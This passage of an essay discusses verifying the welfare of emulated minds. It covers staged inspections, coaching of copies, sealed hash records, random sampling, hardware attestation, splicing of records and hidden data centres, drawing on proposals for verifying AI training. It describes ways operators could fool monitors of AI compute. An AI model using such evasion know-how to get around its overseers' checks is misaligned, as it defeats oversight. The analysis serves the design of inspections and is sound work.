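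A surprise test that followed the same procedure would have produced the same clean result, because the software responded to the test itself. A program could just as easily detect a welfare inspector who asked every mind the same 20 questions, even if the operator somehow missed the login.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on public roads. One of the two Volkswagens they tested emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. They published the results in 2014. Regulators then repeated the tests and threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's new models, and the company admitted to the software in 2015.

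The engineers could do this because Volkswagen sold its cars and did not control the roads. The case shows how easily a company can use software to stage an inspection, but an inspector can't take one of the 200 emulated clerks elsewhere to test it. The clerk stays on the company's computers, and every instrument the inspector reads belongs to the company.

### The mind as a witness

Unlike a pig, a human emulation could describe what happens between visits. It would remember even the rare violence that an assessor's short visit almost always misses. An honest emulated clerk could report in ten minutes how long its shifts are, whether it can refuse work, and what the company does to clerks that complain.

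Emulated animals would probably come first, and most could report how they are treated no better than real animals can. Sandberg proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of living animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as writing that pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one.

Coaching is the most familiar threat to a human emulation's testimony. An hour's delay gives the company 42 days of the clerk's time to rehearse the clerk's answers or frighten it. The clerk also must speak through the company's systems, so it can't talk to the inspector in private and has good reason to fear what will happen afterwards.

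Copying makes coaching much more effective. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the results on every other copy. The company could also rehearse the interview with many copies and show only the best performer. Sandberg and Bostrom note that copies of an emulation can diverge through noise. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of giving a glowing account of its treatment, 300 rehearsals give the company a 95% chance of getting at least one such account (1 − 0.99^300).

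The company could even do this during the interview. In the five seconds that an inspector waits for a reply, one computer running at 1,000 times human speed could produce a thousand five-second replies in succession, each of them something the clerk might have said. The company would pick one, send it, and continue the conversation with the copy that gave it.

Precise memory editing might be harder than it sounds. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that people could build an emulation by copying a brain's parts without understanding how they produce thought. An operator who did this might not know where the memory of a particular shift was stored. The operator could still restore a snapshot, but that removes everything since the snapshot. A clerk restored to 6.45 has lost more than 90 days of work and may be unable to answer a question about a customer it dealt with at eight.

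A company could also create minds that sincerely approve of bad treatment. Bostrom and Shulman warn against "engineered consent", and would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would be glad to exist. A mind that sincerely approved of its treatment would pass every test of honesty, so an inspector would have to look at how it lived as well as whether it objected.

Testimony can be unreliable even without any of this interference. When Eleos interviewed Claude, the model's statements about its own consciousness and welfare changed dramatically with the context of the conversation. An emulation might be steadier because it would have a human's memories and sense of self, but leading questions also change people's answers.

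### What a forewarned operator cannot hide

An operator that controls all access to a mind will always learn of an inspection before the inspector sees anything, so an inspector can't arrive unexpectedly as they could at a farm. The inspection would be worthless only if the operator also knew what to hide and controlled everything the inspector could compare with what the operator shows them.

Operators may often not know what to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that affects mood among other things, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A company could run emulated clerks with a faulty body simulator that kept them in constant mild pain, and attribute their complaints to temperament. Every snapshot and copy made with that simulator would share the fault. A specialist could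 find it even at an inspection booked a month ahead, just as assessors at announced audits find lameness that farmers have stopped noticing.

The second assumption fails whenever a mind deals with the outside world. The 200 clerks write to customers, who keep the letters. If clerk 12 answered a customer at eight o'clock and knows nothing about it at nine, the inspector can find the discrepancy, even though the company had all the warning it needed. Former employees may also talk. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies could look for secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, and the same method might reveal that a company runs far more minds than it admits.

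Even a heavily staged interview can be useful if the staging sometimes fails. Suppose that half of all operators mistreat their minds, but stage interviews so well that only 20% of their inspections produce a complaint, compared with 2% at the other operators. After a complaint, the chance that the operator mistreats its minds rises from 50% to 91%. After an inspection without one, it falls only to 45%. An inspector should therefore take complaints seriously and give very little weight to apparent contentment, because operators have a strong incentive to coach a mind to seem happy and almost none to coach it to complain.

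## Random checks of sealed records in place of surprise visits

An inspector can't go back and see a farm as it was last Tuesday, but an operator of software minds can rerun last Tuesday's computation if it saved the starting state and every later input. An inspector of software minds can therefore announce a visit months ahead and still surprise the operator, as long as the operator doesn't know which past hours the inspector will choose and can no longer alter the records of them.

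Most of the method comes from proposals for checking that AI companies train and use their models as they say they do. These proposals don't deal with welfare, which adds problems of its own.

### How to seal a record and check it

The method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. An operator can therefore give the fingerprint, without the file, to an outsider, who can use it later to check whether the file has changed.

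The hypothetical company from the earlier example runs 200 emulated clerks at 1,000 times human speed. For each hour of a clerk's life, it saves snapshots at the start and end and logs everything that reached the clerk in between. It then deposits the fingerprints of these records with an outside body. To save space, it can build a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one is left. That single fingerprint can seal a million records, and the company needs only about 20 others to prove that a given record was among them.

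The inspector chooses hours at random, but only after the deposit, because a company that knew the choice beforehand could falsify just those hours. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking how somebody trained an AI model, can take its random numbers from the next block of a public blockchain, which does not exist when the trainer seals the records. *OVIG* (2026) also draws on public randomness. Choosing the hours this way also prevents a corrupt inspector from leaking the choice before the deposit.

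The company then hands over the records for the chosen hours. If the fingerprints match, the inspector loads the first snapshot on a separate computer, feeds in the logged inputs and checks that the rerun reaches the same end state as the record. A missing record has to count as a failure, because otherwise the company would have a reason to discard incriminating ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for enforcing rules on the training of large AI models and treated refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

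Once the company has deposited the fingerprints of its records, it gains nothing by keeping an inspector at the door for an hour. But the delay between an event and its deposit matters, because a company that deposits once a day could use that day to run 2.7 years of a clerk's life and seal a more favourable version of events. In tests for *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), recording fingerprints on a blockchain took 11 to 18 seconds, which is three to five hours for a clerk running at that speed. A direct line to the inspectorate could be much faster, and one 32-byte fingerprint a second comes to less than three megabytes a day.

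The records themselves are much bulkier. Logging a language model's choices takes only about a kilobyte per token (roughly a word), according to *IMMACULATE* (2026), but Shavit expects a single saved state of a large model in training to take up terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing the sample soon after each deposit and letting the trainer delete everything else. With records of minds, however, nobody could then investigate a complaint about a deleted hour.

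### What 300 random hours can find

If 1% of the recorded hours are bad, a random sample of 300 hours has a 95% chance of including at least one bad hour, according to the detection formula used for farm visits. Making 300 one-hour visits to a farm at four a year would take 75 years. A computer running at the clerks' speed could rerun 300 hours in 18 minutes.

The chance of detection depends on the share of hours that are bad, not the total number of hours. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same formula to show that 3,200 random checks would detect false records with 96% probability if 0.1% of the records were false. Sampling is therefore cheap for a large operator, but even a tiny share of bad hours can amount to a great deal of suffering, because the 200 clerks together live through about 1.75 billion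 hours a year.

| Share of hours that are bad | Bad hours a year | Random hours needed for a 95% chance | Time to rerun them on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5 million | 300 | 18 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1.75 million | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 0.001% | 17,500 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |

The last row is equivalent to two years of continuous suffering for one clerk. A sample of 300 hours would have a 0.3% chance of finding any of it. An inspectorate should therefore decide how many hours of suffering it is prepared to miss and choose its sample size accordingly.

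Sampling each clerk separately also helps. If the company torments one of its 200 clerks all the time and treats the rest well, 0.5% of the hours are bad, and 300 hours drawn from the whole pool have a 78% chance of including a bad one. Drawing one hour from each clerk would be certain to find the victim, with only 200 draws.

### Whether the record describes what ran

A sealed record may have been false from the start, because the company could run a contented clerk to produce the record while a miserable one does the work.

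One safeguard is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software would occasionally pause the computation, fingerprint what was in memory and store the result where the owner could not change it. The chip would have to trigger these pauses itself, at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake contents just beforehand. Shavit also considers letting an outside server trigger the pause, but the owner could make the swap before passing on the signal, just as an operator could before letting an inspector log in.

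Whoever physically holds the hardware may be able to defeat attestation. Shavit accepts this and would have inspectors examine a random sample of chips, because most such tampering leaves damage that is very hard to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. Individual researchers on low budgets have bypassed leading companies' protections. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

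Baker and colleagues see more promise in separate devices, such as cable taps and power meters, that both sides can examine. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. It would work well for the clerks, because the company would have to show which recorded clerk wrote each letter to a customer, making it hard to sell an unrecorded clerk's work. But the device is meant to stop the results of hidden computing from getting out, and it does not prevent the computing itself, so it would not stop someone who torments minds for pleasure and has no results to send.

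### Undeclared machines and copies

Baker and colleagues want a complete check to establish that declared activity is described correctly, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Sealed records help mainly with the first of these, and an operator who cheats will do so where the checks are weakest.

In a known data centre, inspectors could compare the computing power used with the work declared. The estimate would be rough, because a chip's useful output can range from under 1% to about 90% of its maximum. Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chip suit cases where a small share of undeclared work is not a major concern. That may be acceptable for AI training, but a 5% margin of error across 200 clerks could hide ten people. The company could also claim to have run the same pleasant hour of clerk 137 a thousand times while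 using the machines for something else, so inspectors would have to look for duplicates.

Shavit would find hidden data centres by tracking advanced chips from the factory, listing their owners, and checking serial numbers on a random sample. This is realistic for very large projects, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips. Small projects are much harder to catch. Among ten million chips, inspectors would need about 2.4 million chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of that for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but only about 77,000 for a run 30 times larger. Nobody knows how much computing power an emulation would need, but tormenting a single one could be a very small project by these standards.

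Human witnesses could fill part of the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors, all for the same length of time, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. The proposal relies on the hundreds of people who work on a large AI model, but a company whose staff are mostly emulations might have only a few human employees, all of them loyal.

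### Making the rerun match

Rerunning a calculation on a computer can give a slightly different result, because computers round numbers as they calculate and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues conclude that the use of an AI model can be repeated exactly if the operator records every random choice, uses whole-number arithmetic and fixes the rounding rules. Training is harder to repeat, so *SciCheck* measures how far the rerun ends from the sealed result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers both training and use, also allows for small numerical differences.

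Any such allowance gives a cheat some room. If it is too small, inspectors will accuse honest operators, and if it is too large, they will accept edited records. For AI workflows that don't repeat exactly, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* identifies this threshold as the limit on what a check can show, so more samples would not solve the problem. Emulations may be especially sensitive, since one mistimed nerve signal can alter many later ones. A law requiring sealed records should therefore also require emulations to be exactly repeatable.

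Random reruns are also poor at finding a splice. To remove clerk 12's 90 days of distress, the company could join the record from before them to the record from after, and only the hour containing the join would fail a rerun. Baker and colleagues discuss the same trick in AI training, and recommend low-compute tests on every segment instead of high-compute tests on a few. Here, the deposit times would show a gap of just over two hours in real time. To fill it, the company would have to run 90 pleasant days for the record alongside the real ones. That takes extra computing power, so an accurate count of its machines is essential.

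### Reading welfare from a record

Inspectors could easily read from the logs how long a clerk worked, when it rested and whether the company ignored its requests to stop. Distress is much harder to detect, because no one has a validated way to read suffering from the state of an emulated brain. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad hours they see, the 95% chance in the first row of the table falls to 78%.

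An inspector could also load a randomly chosen snapshot on the inspectorate's own computer and interview the clerk there. The clerk's testimony would be much more trustworthy than in a live interview on the company's machines, because the company could not interfere. But this would not undo coaching from before the deposit, and a frightened clerk might not believe that it was out of the company's reach.

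Sealing also lets inspectors keep their tests secret. Shavit points out that the operator has to commit to a record before it knows how anyone will examine it. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could keep records until better tests exist. A company might then hesitate to mistreat a clerk in a way that inspectors can't yet recognise, because they might later find it in the records.

### Seals and random inspections in nuclear safeguards

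The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses both seals and surprise inspections. Its inspectors seal containers and equipment so they can tell whether anyone has opened them. At some plants that make reactor fuel, the operator regularly files declarations in an electronic "mailbox" and can't change them afterwards. Inspectors then arrive at random times, with little notice, and compare the material with the declarations. The clerks' company would do much the same with its fingerprints, except that the inspector would rerun an hour instead of measuring uranium.

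Baker and colleagues borrow other IAEA practices for data centres, including tamper-evident cameras and checks for hidden rooms during construction. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world's largest AI training runs, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The comparison with nuclear inspection fails because a company can copy a clerk and keep the original, so a count of the declared clerks would still be correct. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by checking the plant's stock. Nuclear inspectors also miss violations, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of them from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

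### Hosting by an independent party

As an alternative to checks of the company's records, the law could require clerks to run on an independent host's computers. The company would send work to the host and get the results back, but it could not pause, copy or replace a clerk. This would remove most opportunities for staging, much as a farmer could not tidy up for an audit if the animals lived in someone else's barn.

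The host would then have all the power the company had before. If the company chose and paid the host, a strict host could lose business, as a strict certification body could under Red Tractor. Sandberg suggested giving emulations legal protection for the hardware they run on, or ownership of it, perhaps with encryption or tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski replies that the people enforcing those rights would be no more trustworthy than anyone else. He favours competing protection agencies, and also suggests letting minds choose which country's laws they live under, so that no single body controls them.

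Emulated animals could not choose a host or sign a contract, so Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on an abused animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but Chomanski concedes that it would also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place.

Hosting is the better protection for a mind the operator hands over, because it prevents mistreatment that sealed records would only reveal later. It does not protect a copy the operator made beforehand and kept. The host should also seal its own records, since it has as much control as the operator over what an inspector sees.

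### Who may look inside

A complete record of a clerk's hour includes the clerk's private thoughts. Random selection would sometimes pick an hour of grief or a conversation with a friend. If checks required the clerk's permission, a company that mistreated its clerks could force them to refuse.

Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, would handle a similar problem with trade secrets by using a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides can secure. An agreed program examines the records there and reports little more than a pass or a fail. In the clerks' case, such a program could check most hours without anyone reading them, and a person would look only after a fail.

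The stored snapshots are a bigger risk than the inspectors. A thief who steals a snapshot can run the clerk and do anything to it, whereas a stolen farm medicine book reveals only a list of treatments. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy of digital minds can amount to kidnapping. Baker and colleagues list several ways to protect sensitive data, including keeping it for only a few days or storing only a random sample that the inspector draws from the fingerprints. Both options leave fewer records for better tests in the future. For minds, short storage seems safer, with longer storage for any hour under investigation.

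### Whether a rerun repeats the suffering

If a computation can suffer, running it again may make it suffer again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right, an inspector who reran an hour of suffering would create a second hour of it.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends this view, which he calls Duplication. He argues against Unification, the view that identical brain states share a single experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Bostrom finds this implausible. He adds that if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

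The philosopher Arnold Zuboff argued for Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed sides. Zuboff reasons that if you were one of the brains, no single step would move you, yet you would end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain one says moved. If Zuboff is right, an exact rerun is harmless, but one that drifts because of rounding errors could create new suffering.

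Assuming Duplication, sampling repeats less suffering than it first appears to. In every row of the table above, the sample contains about three bad hours on average, because the rarer the bad hours are, the more hours the inspector has to draw. An inspector who reran the hours one at a time and stopped at the first bad one would repeat at most one bad hour. In the first row, finding that hour could expose 17.5 million others. Stopping early prevents the most suffering with the worst operators. If every hour were bad, a full sample would repeat 300 hours of suffering instead of one.

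Inspectors could avoid most reruns by checking for distress separately from checking that the record is genuine. They could look for distress in saved states without running them, since a paused mind experiences nothing. To verify the record, they could briefly recompute small, randomly chosen parts of the brain, using logged signals from the surrounding parts. Bostrom argues that a single logic gate is far too simple to support experience, and that a second stream of experience begins to emerge only when a large enough part runs separately for long enough. If he is right, small fragments should be safe to recompute, although nobody knows where the limit lies.

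Cryptography might eventually make even these fragments unnecessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests that a provider could seal intermediate states and produce mathematical proofs only for randomly chosen steps. The inspector would check the proofs without running the mind. But the provider might have to repeat part of the computation to produce a proof, so the ethical question could arise again on the provider's machines.

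Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary ones, since death is usually bad partly because it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. When an exact rerun ends, no memory is lost, because the original clerk has already lived through the same hour and carried on. But a copy that has been interviewed has met the inspector, may have learned that its employer deceived it, and may not want to be switched off. An inspectorate that interviews snapshots should be ready to offer those copies somewhere to live.
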